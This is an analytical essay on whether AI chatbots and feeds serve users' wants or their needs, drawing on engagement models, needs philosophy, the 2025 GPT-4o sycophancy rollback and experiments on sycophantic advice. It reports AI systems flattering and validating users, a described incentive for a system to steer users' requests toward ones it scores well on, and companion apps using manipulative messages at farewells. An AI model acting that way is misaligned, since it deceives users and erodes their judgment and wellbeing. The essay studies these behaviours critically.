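Changes that make content more valuable, such as making a video funnier, often make it more moreish too. Suppose that in the same example *v̄* rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to *p*. Utility then climbs from 10 to a peak of 11 at *p* = 0.5, before falling to zero near *p* = 0.93, where sessions average almost nineteen items. If the platform followed engagement, it would raise utility only until *p* reached 0.5.

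Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations of *p*, *q* and *v̄* a content manifold, and compare manifolds to kinds of food. Making salad more appetising generally leaves people better off, but making potato chips more appetising may not. They prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most useful for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second problem can occur even when users have perfect self-control, for example if an assistant took ten messages to explain recursion when two would do.

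If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility. In the example, suppose *p* never exceeds 0.1, *v̄* stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best content produces sessions of five items. Then the user loses at most about 1.3 units of utility out of roughly 10.

The model shows that good intentions can produce these results, but not how often they do. It leaves out habit formation, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit it to data from any platform. It also describes a feed better than the student's assistant, since she gets her code in seconds and leaves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends this kind of model to chatbots. Its example of a therapy chatbot whose constant validation prolongs conversations and delays the client's progress is closer to the worry about needs.

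Shirali asks whether users could correct such a system by refusing what tempts them. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes and a useful one for four. An algorithm that maximises time spent will recommend the useful item only if she opens the tempting one less than 40% of the times it appears. Each time she refuses, she gives up the tempting item's small benefit, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead adapt to the algorithm instead. They need much less foresight if they can signal strong disinterest with a little effort, for instance by clicking an extra button.

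### When creators compete for engagement

So far the platform has chosen from a fixed stock of content, but people make content with the ranking in mind. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model two or more creators who each decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline. In the simplest version:

utility to the user = quality − tricks/*t* + α

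engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the utility of content made with no effort, and γ is at least 0 but less than 1, so tricks take less effort to produce than quality. The platform recommends the most engaging item among those that give the user non-negative utility. Creators gain from being recommended.

Suppose α = 1 and tricks take no effort. If the platform recommends at random, creators gain nothing from effort, so they all post plain content and the user gets a utility of 1. If the platform ranks by engagement, any creator who leaves the user with utility above zero will lose to a rival who adds a few more tricks. Creators therefore add tricks until the user's utility is zero. They may also invest in quality, but only because it lets them add more tricks.

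Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and α is positive, user welfare at equilibrium is strictly lower under engagement ranking than under random recommendation, which chooses only among items the user would accept. At equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. If α is zero or negative, user welfare is zero under both methods.

The result can reverse when users differ in tolerance. In a version of the model based on Kleinberg and colleagues' account of watch time, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user in which engagement ranking beats random recommendation. One likely reason is that a creator who wants both audiences has to satisfy the less tolerant one, which leaves the more tolerant users with some benefit. This reversal requires the two tolerances to be fairly close. When they are far enough apart, random recommendation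 wins again in some cases. Nobody has yet worked out in general which method wins.

Another of their theorems is more relevant to the dispute about profit. When users' tolerances vary enough, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because creators split the audience into small groups and invest little in any of them. A platform that cared only about advertising revenue could then be losing some of it by ranking this way. It might switch to ranking by quality if it could observe quality, but often it can't.

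The welfare theorem has not been tested empirically. Immorlica and colleagues tested a different prediction, that quality and tricks go together, on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. Tweets that readers judged angrier had somewhat more favourites, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. The correlation is weak, and it uses favourites to measure quality, although favouriting a tweet is also just behaviour. The model also includes commercial motives. Its platform could be entirely benevolent, but its creators compete for attention, which in practice often earns them money.

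### Surveys, return visits and conversation

Critics can reply that engagement is better evidence than these models imply. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings gave shoppers substantial, though uneven, gains over a uniform list of bestsellers. The gains were in consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Economists usually estimate this from people's choices, so the estimate can leave out the harm from a choice that someone later regrets.

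Makers also have better signals than clicks. They can survey people about what they think of their own behaviour, and *The Inversion Problem* explains why they need not survey everybody. If a sample shows that 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating Doritos and 18-year-old athletes don't, the company can apply the difference to millions of similar customers. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the pattern of answers can reveal moreishness, the quality that makes content hard to stop consuming. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content probably has high value but is also moreish. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that workshop participants from seven major platforms saw much unrealised potential in such signals, but also serious problems with the quantity and quality of the data.

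Survey answers can reflect temptation too. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models both choices and ratings as weighted averages of an item's enrichment (its real worth to the user) and its temptation. It assumes that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing, but not necessarily all the weight. Suppose finished code scores 1 for enrichment and 9 for temptation, while a hint scores 8 and 1. If the student weights the two equally, she rates the code 5 and the hint 4.5. She would rate the hint higher only if she gave enrichment more than 8/15 of the weight. Even a perfectly reflective student can report only what she knows, and she may not know at the time that she couldn't have written the function herself.

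Knowing what would enrich a user is not enough to help her either. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them once rented the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Similarly, an assistant's hints don't help a student who leaves for a rival assistant. The researchers conclude that a recommender must also know what the user would otherwise be doing. If a student is putting off revision, it may be best to recommend nothing.

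A return visit shows only that the visit is worth more to the user than her alternative. The user in the worked example opens the app even at *p* = 0.9, when she has lost nine-tenths of the benefit. Return visits still seem to avoid the weaknesses of surveys, because people eventually abandon a product that does them no good. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching the number of active users alongside session length, since long sessions and a shrinking audience point to moreish content. The platform gets this warning earlier if its users' alternatives vary, because those with the best alternatives leave first.

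Return visits are also difficult to use in practice. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how data on them are sparse and delayed, and how any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. Return visits can even be misleading when the need is competence, since a student who has mastered recursion stops asking about it.

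Chatbots are a more serious challenge to the informational explanation. A person scrolling through a feed has few ways to explain what she needs, but a chatbot user can say what she is trying to do, and the chatbot can ask. If she requests a piece of writing, for example, it can ask whether she will have to write it herself in an exam, which her clicks could not reveal.

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the inversion problem to AI assistants. In one example, a user has ChatGPT complete her homework when she needs expertise in the subject. They argue that people often struggle to articulate their needs even when asked, and that explaining themselves again in every conversation takes a lot of effort. Their system instead infers motives from days of computer use.

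An assistant also has to act on what it learns. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested whether language models could infer what a character in a short story knew and predict what the character would do. Even large models, including GPT-5, did much worse at predicting the behaviour than at identifying what the character knew. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the size of that gap today is uncertain.

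When the student pastes in the exercise, she could still tell the assistant about her exam in one sentence if it asked. Missing information therefore explains needs-blindness less well in chatbots than in feeds. The lack of information is a more serious problem in training and evaluation. To find out whether asking about exams helps students, a developer would have to learn, weeks later, which of them could write the function on paper.

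### Whether removing the profit motive would be enough

A maker with no interest in profit might still build systems that don't serve needs, so the commercial explanation may be incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes already gave one reason to think so, and Kleinberg and colleagues add another. They imagine a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed purely on the user's behalf. Without further information, the plug-in would also have to put the most engaging content first.

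*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) comes closest to a real test of this view. For six months around the 2024 US election, researchers used a browser extension to re-rank the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. They randomly assigned each person to an alternative ranking or the platform's own, and found that polarization could be reduced without sacrificing engagement. This suggests that the platforms could have had the benefit without losing any use, which seems to count against the commercial explanation, but a company that doesn't care about polarization has no reason to look for such a ranking. The researchers also had theory-based rankings selected by expert judges, and they measured the outcome they hoped to improve. The experiment therefore removed the profit motive and added information at the same time, so it cannot show what either change would have done alone. Reducing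 polarization is also not the same as meeting a need.

The informational explanation has its own limit, as *The Inversion Problem* concedes. A company that ultimately wants only to maximise engagement has no inversion problem, because its data already measure what it wants. Exam results would let the charity pick the version that teaches, but a company that earns more from finished code would have a reason to ignore them. Without the results, the charity might still choose badly, so removing the profit motive would be enough only where the maker already knows what its users need or can easily find out.

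## The view that AI should serve what people want

The commercial and informational explanations both assume that the assistant failed the programming student when it gave her finished code. Many economists and liberal philosophers would say that it did its job, because she is an adult and asked for something that harmed nobody else. If she fails the exam, that was her risk to take, and the assistant is no more to blame than a library that lends novels to people with exams coming up. On this view, "needs-blind" may accurately describe current AI without being a criticism of it.

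### Who judges what is good for her

Economists call this principle consumer sovereignty. It holds that what an economy produces should depend on what consumers choose, not on what officials or experts think they ought to have. The main argument for it is that people know more about their own lives than anyone else does. The student may have another deadline tonight, a father in hospital or a firm plan to practise on Saturday, and any of these could make the finished code a sensible choice. She also has more reason than the assistant's maker to choose well, because she will sit the exam. Even if an outsider did know better, many people would object to overriding her choice for her own good, which is called paternalism, because it treats an adult like a child.

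The economist John Harsanyi defended a more careful version in a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. Under his principle of preference autonomy, a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good or bad for her. By this he meant her true preferences, which are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. These can differ from the preferences she shows in her behaviour, so the student can be wrong about what is good for her, but only as judged by her own true preferences.

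Philosophers who take needs seriously reply that a need has a claim on other people that no desire has, however strong. They disagree about how many other philosophers share this view. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, reports that many philosophers give claims of need a special role in ethics. Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, finds that appeals to need have won little support, and that philosophers of education have typically thought that talking about needs does nothing to clarify educators' problems.

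David Wiggins based part of his case on a difference between the words "need" and "want". A sailor with scurvy who needs vitamin C also needs ascorbic acid, because they are the same substance. But he may want vitamin C and refuse ascorbic acid if he doesn't know that. His need doesn't depend on what the substance is called, so other people can check a claim of need in a way they can't check a want. Harry Frankfurt, in *Necessity and Desire* (1984), proposed a principle of precedence, which holds that if one person needs something that another merely wants, meeting the need is morally preferable, other things being equal. He excluded needs that someone has only because of a desire she could give up.

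These arguments are persuasive about whose claim comes first when people compete for the same thing. A hospital could use them to decide whom to treat, or a developer to decide which of two products to build. They do not show that an assistant should put the student's need ahead of what she wants, because nobody else is competing with her for the assistant's answer. Anyone who thinks it should must also defend paternalism or show that something is wrong with the want.

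The student's need to practise recursion looks instrumental, since it comes from her aim of passing the course. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, gives the example of someone who needs to practise an instrument only because she wants to play it. Some philosophers hold that all needs depend on goals, a position that McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, calls instrumentalism. For an instrumentalist, the homework case is a conflict between two things the student wants, a finished exercise tonight and a pass in three weeks, so Harsanyi's principle can deal with it without a separate idea of need.

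Adapted preferences are a more serious problem for consumer sovereignty. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people adjust their wants to what they can get, so someone who has long gone without something may stop wanting it. A student who has failed at mathematics since she was twelve may no longer want to understand anything technical and may ask only for help getting marks. If an AI assistant's service to her is measured by what she wants, helping her get marks will count as serving her well.

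More information might not bring the lost want back. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences can change without the person learning anything or reasoning better, for instance because of oppressive or addictive surroundings. The new preferences are then no more informed than the old ones. However, an outsider cannot easily tell a preference changed in this way from an ordinary one, because a student who has given up on understanding programming and a student who finds it dull can type the same request.

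### Whether she can know what she needs

Defenders of wants can also point out that theorists have not agreed on what a need is, and that people may not know their own needs under any definition. McLeod argues that people can know what they need but cannot feel it. Watkins and Human overstate this argument when they cite McLeod as questioning whether people can know their needs at all.

McLeod contrasts needs with pain. Anyone who feels pain is in pain, and knows it without working it out. But suppose Al sees a pub during a long country walk and says that he needs a drink. He feels thirsty, but if he has taken a medicine that causes thirst, he may not need a drink. Someone with a stomach injury may need water but also need to avoid drinking it. Trees need water and feel nothing. A need is therefore related to a feeling roughly as a disease is to a symptom. Al infers that he needs a drink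 from his thirst and from general knowledge, gained by induction, about what happens to bodies without water. He should drop the inference if he remembers taking the medicine.

A doctor reasons about a patient in much the same way, and the patient may learn that they need dialysis only from the doctor. Symptoms can also be less informative than thirst. Recurrent knee pain suggests that something is wrong, but does not show whether the knee needs exercise or surgery.

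If people could feel their needs, each person would be the best authority on her own, and nobody could justify paternalism by appeal to needs. McLeod observes that this would be convenient for political theorists, which gives them a motive to believe it but isn't evidence that it is true. He still thinks that, in everyday cases, people normally know their own needs better than the person they are talking to does. The student knows whether she needs sleep, but she may misjudge whether she could write a recursive function unaided, particularly if she has just read a clear solution and found it obvious.

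McLeod's account should encourage anyone who hopes to build needs-aware AI, because on his account needs can be inferred from signs, without access to a person's feelings. But he limits his argument to vital needs, such as food and water. He leaves out needs that people have only as agents, because those may involve ideas about what makes a good person. The student's need for competence at programming is closer to these than to a plant's need for water, since a test that reveals she lacks the skill can't establish that she ought to care about having it.

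### Who gets to say what people need

The third argument concerns power, and its usual illustration is the Soviet Union. The Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Ágnes Heller and György Márkus called the Soviet system a dictatorship over needs in their 1983 book of that name. *Needs Under Dictatorship*, by Walford, describes their account. Planners issued binding orders to every enterprise, but without a market they could not see what people would buy, and they devoted resources to goods that nobody wanted. Flats, heating, clothes and theatre tickets were "due to the state", which meant that the state could withdraw them and that citizens owed it gratitude. Walford adds that if the masses are unenthusiastic, rulers who believe they express the people's true interests will conclude that somebody has misled the people.

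Human and Watkins concede that AI could give someone similar power. In *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* they imagine a system that tells a person she really needs B, not A, or that it will meet a need only if she does something in return. They note that politicians and advertisers already use the word "need" to suggest that there are no alternatives. They also compare a medical system that offers a patient options for care with one that is allowed to determine and rank the patient's needs, which gives it substantially more power. A commercial assistant with that authority might well list its maker's paid tutoring plan among the student's needs.

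The Soviet example is a weaker objection to needs-aware AI than it first appears. Soviet citizens suffered because one organisation controlled nearly all supplies, much of what they needed never arrived, and they could not go elsewhere. A student who dislikes an AI assistant's view of her needs can switch to another assistant. The comparison is closer if her university permits only one assistant, or if she cannot move years of notes out of the one she uses.

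A company that refuses to define people's needs still has power over them, because it can shape what they want. As Feldman explains in *Needs*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that post-war consumer society kept itself stable by satisfying false needs that it had created. Heller criticised manipulated needs under capitalism as well as the Soviet dictatorship over needs. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar complaint about advertising in 1958, and Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known answer. Hayek pointed out that almost all wants beyond the most basic come from other people. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make the want for novels unimportant.

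Hayek's answer works for novels, but less well for a product that people want more because using it has made them less able to do without it. If each exercise the assistant completes leaves the student less prepared for the next, she will want the assistant more every week even though it has not improved.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how an AI system could also acquire an incentive to change its users' requests, which they call a context manipulation incentive. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on average when the student asks for finished code and 0.6 when she asks for a lesson, because lessons are harder to do well. If it maximises its total score over all her requests, it gains 0.3 each time it gets her to ask for code instead of a lesson. A system that optimises each answer separately, ignoring its effect on later requests, does not have this incentive.

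### How much people value generative AI

Hundreds of millions of people keep using chatbots, though they could stop at any time. Those who think AI should serve what people want take this as evidence that chatbots help their users, and economists have tried to estimate how much.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether he or she would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, which the researchers drew at random from seven between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

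probability of accepting *p* dollars = Λ(α + β ln *p*)

Here Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the data determine α and β. The median is the price at which a user is equally likely to accept or refuse, *p* = exp(−α/β). The mean is the area, up to $500, under the curve of the share of users who would keep access at each price.

The median was about $11.40 a month and the mean was $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives the researchers' estimate of the annual consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, about $172 billion. For comparison, the paper puts worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI at about $14.2 billion in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by two of the same economists, $97 billion for 2024. The latest figure, from Stanford Digital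 Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the growth in those months came from new users.

The mean is much larger than the median because a minority of users accounts for most of the value. Half of all users would apparently give up every AI tool for a month for the price of a cheap lunch, but about 12% of respondents turned down even $500. If each of them counts as exactly $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean.

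The answers are also hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis and leaves out effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise. For the student, the loss of expertise matters most. Suppose in September she can do an exercise herself in an hour and would give up her assistant for $20 a month. After a term of getting finished code from it, she can't do the exercises at all and would demand $200. Her measured surplus has risen tenfold because she has become less competent. Regular users' median valuations were $36.90 higher than those of infrequent users. This could mean that the tools are especially useful to regular users or that they have come to depend on them, and it is impossible to determine which from the survey.

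The estimate of $183 billion a year also compares current AI with no AI. It does not compare an assistant that hands over code with one that teaches, so it cannot show whether people would be better off with a different product. Still, it would be unreasonable to attribute the whole sum to dependence. Most respondents used the tools to find information, and more than half used them for practical guidance, which must often have helped them meet a need. Human and Watkins never denied this, and meeting needs could be worth that much even as a by-product.

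### Requests instead of clicks

Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) compares social media to a diner where a customer orders an egg-white omelette and the waiter brings cake because he saw her looking at it. Eventually the menu lists only cake. A language model can instead act on what people ask for. This is an advantage if people's requests usually reflect their considered wants better than what they look at does. For instance, a student can tell a chatbot at the start of the school year not to give her answers before she has tried.

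But explicit requests can also reflect short-term wants, as when someone orders cake. The student's explicit request at eleven at night reflected her deadline more than her plans for the year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give more general reasons why AI developers should not use preferences as the standard for aligning a system's behaviour.

They argue that a preference leaves out why a person ranks one option above another, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values that may favour something else in a different situation. A system could learn from one stressful evening that the student prefers code to hints, and then give her code on a free Sunday when she would have welcomed a hint. Some values also have no common scale, so a person may have no ranking between two options. A single reward score cannot represent this, because it always rates one option higher or both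 the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people who compare answers during training mostly judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than saying what they would like for themselves. Developers are therefore already doing something other than satisfying preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make such standards explicit and align general-purpose assistants with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person values. It helps her make an informed choice when a decision is hard, without trying to optimise her life. It can put her values ahead of her immediate request, and it respects other people.

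This proposal suits the student better than plain obedience, but it does not settle how the assistant should help her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list "solving math homework" among the narrow tasks for which a single reward score can be appropriate, because people know how to weigh, for example, correctness against length. A programming exercise seems similar. The score fails only because the exam lies outside the task, so someone has to decide whether the assistant's job is to finish the exercise or to help a student learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such decisions to negotiation among everyone with a stake in them. This is more democratic than leaving them to a company, but people other than the student still have a say in what counts as helping her.

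### What the student herself would approve

One compromise is for the assistant to serve the student's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and had time to think. This is close to what Harsanyi meant by true preferences. The assistant can tell her that finished code will give her no practice for a written exam, and then do as she asks. Or it can estimate what she would want if she understood this, and act on the estimate. The first approach respects her choice much more, because the second lets the assistant refuse her request while claiming to serve her preferences. That is uncomfortably close to telling her that her need is really B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because they do not settle what to do when someone's values change.

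Another compromise is to serve needs that users name or approve. In September the student might tell the assistant that she needs to pass a written exam and that it should offer hints first. This answers much of the objection about power, because she defines the need herself. But it could go wrong in the way the philosopher Nancy Fraser described in her work on welfare offices, which Feldman summarises. Claimants had to describe their needs using criteria that officials had already set, and the offices then treated problems with social causes as private ones. Fraser wanted people to be able to interpret their own needs, and a settings page with five learning goals to tick would give the student little more freedom to do so than those claimants had.

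She also cannot name a need she has never heard of, but the assistant can suggest one, much as a doctor suggests a diagnosis, and she can accept or reject it. This makes approval more useful than naming alone. Marcuse would still have objected that people can decide what they truly need only when they are free from manipulation, and a student may readily approve any suggestion that keeps the product convenient.

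In the homework case, most of these positions would allow the assistant to mention the exam once, offer a hint, and hand over the code if the student still wants it. Defenders of consumer sovereignty can accept this because it gives her information, and defenders of needs can accept it because it gives her a chance to practise.

They differ when a student who asked for hints in September demands code in October. She wished for both, and Harsanyi's test favours whichever she would endorse with full information and a clear head, which she may not have at eleven at night. If she has both and still chooses the code, Harsanyi would give it to her, while someone who suspects that years of failure have lowered her ambitions might keep urging her to take a hint. Another student may never have mentioned her goals. The maker has to choose whether its assistant asks about them, and if it doesn't ask,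 it will usually give her the code.

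## Whether chatbots tuned to user approval work against users' needs

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had preferred in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them too much. A company might release such a version knowingly if it cares only about revenue, or by mistake if it cares about its users but has measured little besides their approval. OpenAI and the New York Times have described the decision to release it in enough detail to examine both explanations.

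### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement issued soon after the update was withdrawn, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

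OpenAI did not publish the weights of these signals, but an invented example shows how one signal can weaken the influence of another that is still in use. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If approval makes up four-tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Training rewards the flattering answer more whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total, even though the candid answer still scores two points higher on the primary signal.

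According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' impressions. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

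Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. Staff came to call the best performer HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. In its own accounts, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its measures in user tests but does not mention that HH made users more likely to return daily.

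The accounts also differ on whether staff warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy without raising it in the formal review. But if the newspaper is right, some people at OpenAI already knew what was wrong with HH and lacked only a measurement of the problem to weigh against the rise in daily use.

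OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a late-March update, and say it was one of the recent versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI cited in its explanation was new in the April update, it can't have made the March version sycophantic.

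Users got rid of HH themselves, which is a fair point for people who think AI should serve wants. But their complaints contradicted the preferences other users had shown through clicks and return visits, and the flattery was blatant enough for anyone to notice.

A user can be flattered and still get what they need. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, and some families have sued. The reporters had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

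### Advice that people rate highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science* that does have comparison groups, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave them 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions.

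On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by construction and the models' rate was 51%. The rates for the other two sets of prompts exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the action. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The study therefore shows that models tended to take the user's side when they took a side.

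Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 preprint with the same title lists 1,604 participants because it lacks the second experiment. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

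| Experiment | People | Effect of affirming replies on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters they wrote to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments they also said they were about 13% more likely to return to the model with similar questions.

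Relatedness to other people is one of Deci and Ryan's three psychological needs, and repairing a quarrel often helps meet it. These experiments are therefore fairly direct evidence that a company could make a model worse at serving a need by training it on users' ratings. The effect in real life may be smaller, because participants reported their intentions after only one exchange and the researchers compared affirmation with criticism, not with a neutral reply. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

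HH's users could see that it was flattering them, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' research often called the affirming models "objective" or "fair". Users who see a model this way would be unlikely to complain, so public protest is a poor safeguard against this kind of sycophancy.

The participants' ratings in these experiments would have misled a charity as easily as a company. Social sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues' name for affirming the users themselves, also appeared in open-weight models, which people can run without using the maker's product. This suggests that the sycophancy comes more from something the models' training has in common, perhaps its reliance on human approval, than from any one company's way of earning money. However, companies made all 11 models, so the study cannot show what a maker without commercial interests would have produced.

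More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no such instructions. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one version, and another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

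In the policy discussions, people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other. They gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the model without special instructions, which was already quite sycophantic. On one set of questions, that model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time. A company that tuned it to ratings would therefore have a reason to avoid candour but not to add flattery.

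Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so sycophancy did no measurable harm on this task. But writing an email to complain about the wrong headphones is easier than learning recursion. They cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues that is much closer to the programming student's situation. In it, sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

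It is also unclear whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing with them or for sounding cold. A maker could remedy coldness by making candid replies warmer, with no loss of approval, but if people disliked the disagreement itself, candour will lose the maker some approval. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment favours disagreement as the explanation, because affirmation raised ratings while a warm style made little difference, though its participants read only a single reply.

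### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on longer use, which included an observational study and a randomised trial. People often confuse the evidence from the two.

In the observational study, software searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional involvement, and 4,076 users answered a survey. Most users rarely showed such signs. A small minority of the heaviest users of voice mode accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs, and some of these users showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues could not tell from these data whether increasing involvement came from the model or from something else in the person's life.

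For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or one with a more engaging personality, and to have a daily conversation that was personal, practical or about whatever the person liked. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

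Only the comparisons between assigned groups are randomised evidence. The first reports, including OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, described some advantages of voice over text, depending on length of use. But participants chose how long to talk, and the voice may have influenced that choice, so adjusting for time meant the groups were no longer strictly comparable. The revised abstract of the trial's own paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

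Regardless of group, people who used the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. This is a correlation, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

Overall, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they also spent less time with other people. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it is unclear whether either change would have happened without it. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a benefit from a companion app marketed as a friend who always listens. If a chatbot eases loneliness while its user sees fewer people, it may be what Max-Neef called a pseudo-satisfier, or it may have met part of the need. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to follow people for much longer than a month.

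The engaging voice was the closest the trial came to testing a design meant to hold people's attention, and it did no detectable harm compared with the neutral voice. That counts against the claim that anything built to be engaging is bad for people. But each kind of chatbot had only about 330 users, so the trial could easily have missed harm limited to a few vulnerable people.

### When the user says goodbye

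Missing information is a weaker excuse when a user has said what she wants, as when she tells a companion app that she is leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines these farewells. Its preliminary study found that a substantial proportion of users, especially the more engaged ones, say goodbye before they close the app. The researchers then audited popular apps, including Replika, to see whether they answered farewells with emotionally manipulative messages. The paper describes companion apps as exploiting this moment to prolong engagement. It also notes that the apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their revenue depends on how much people use them.

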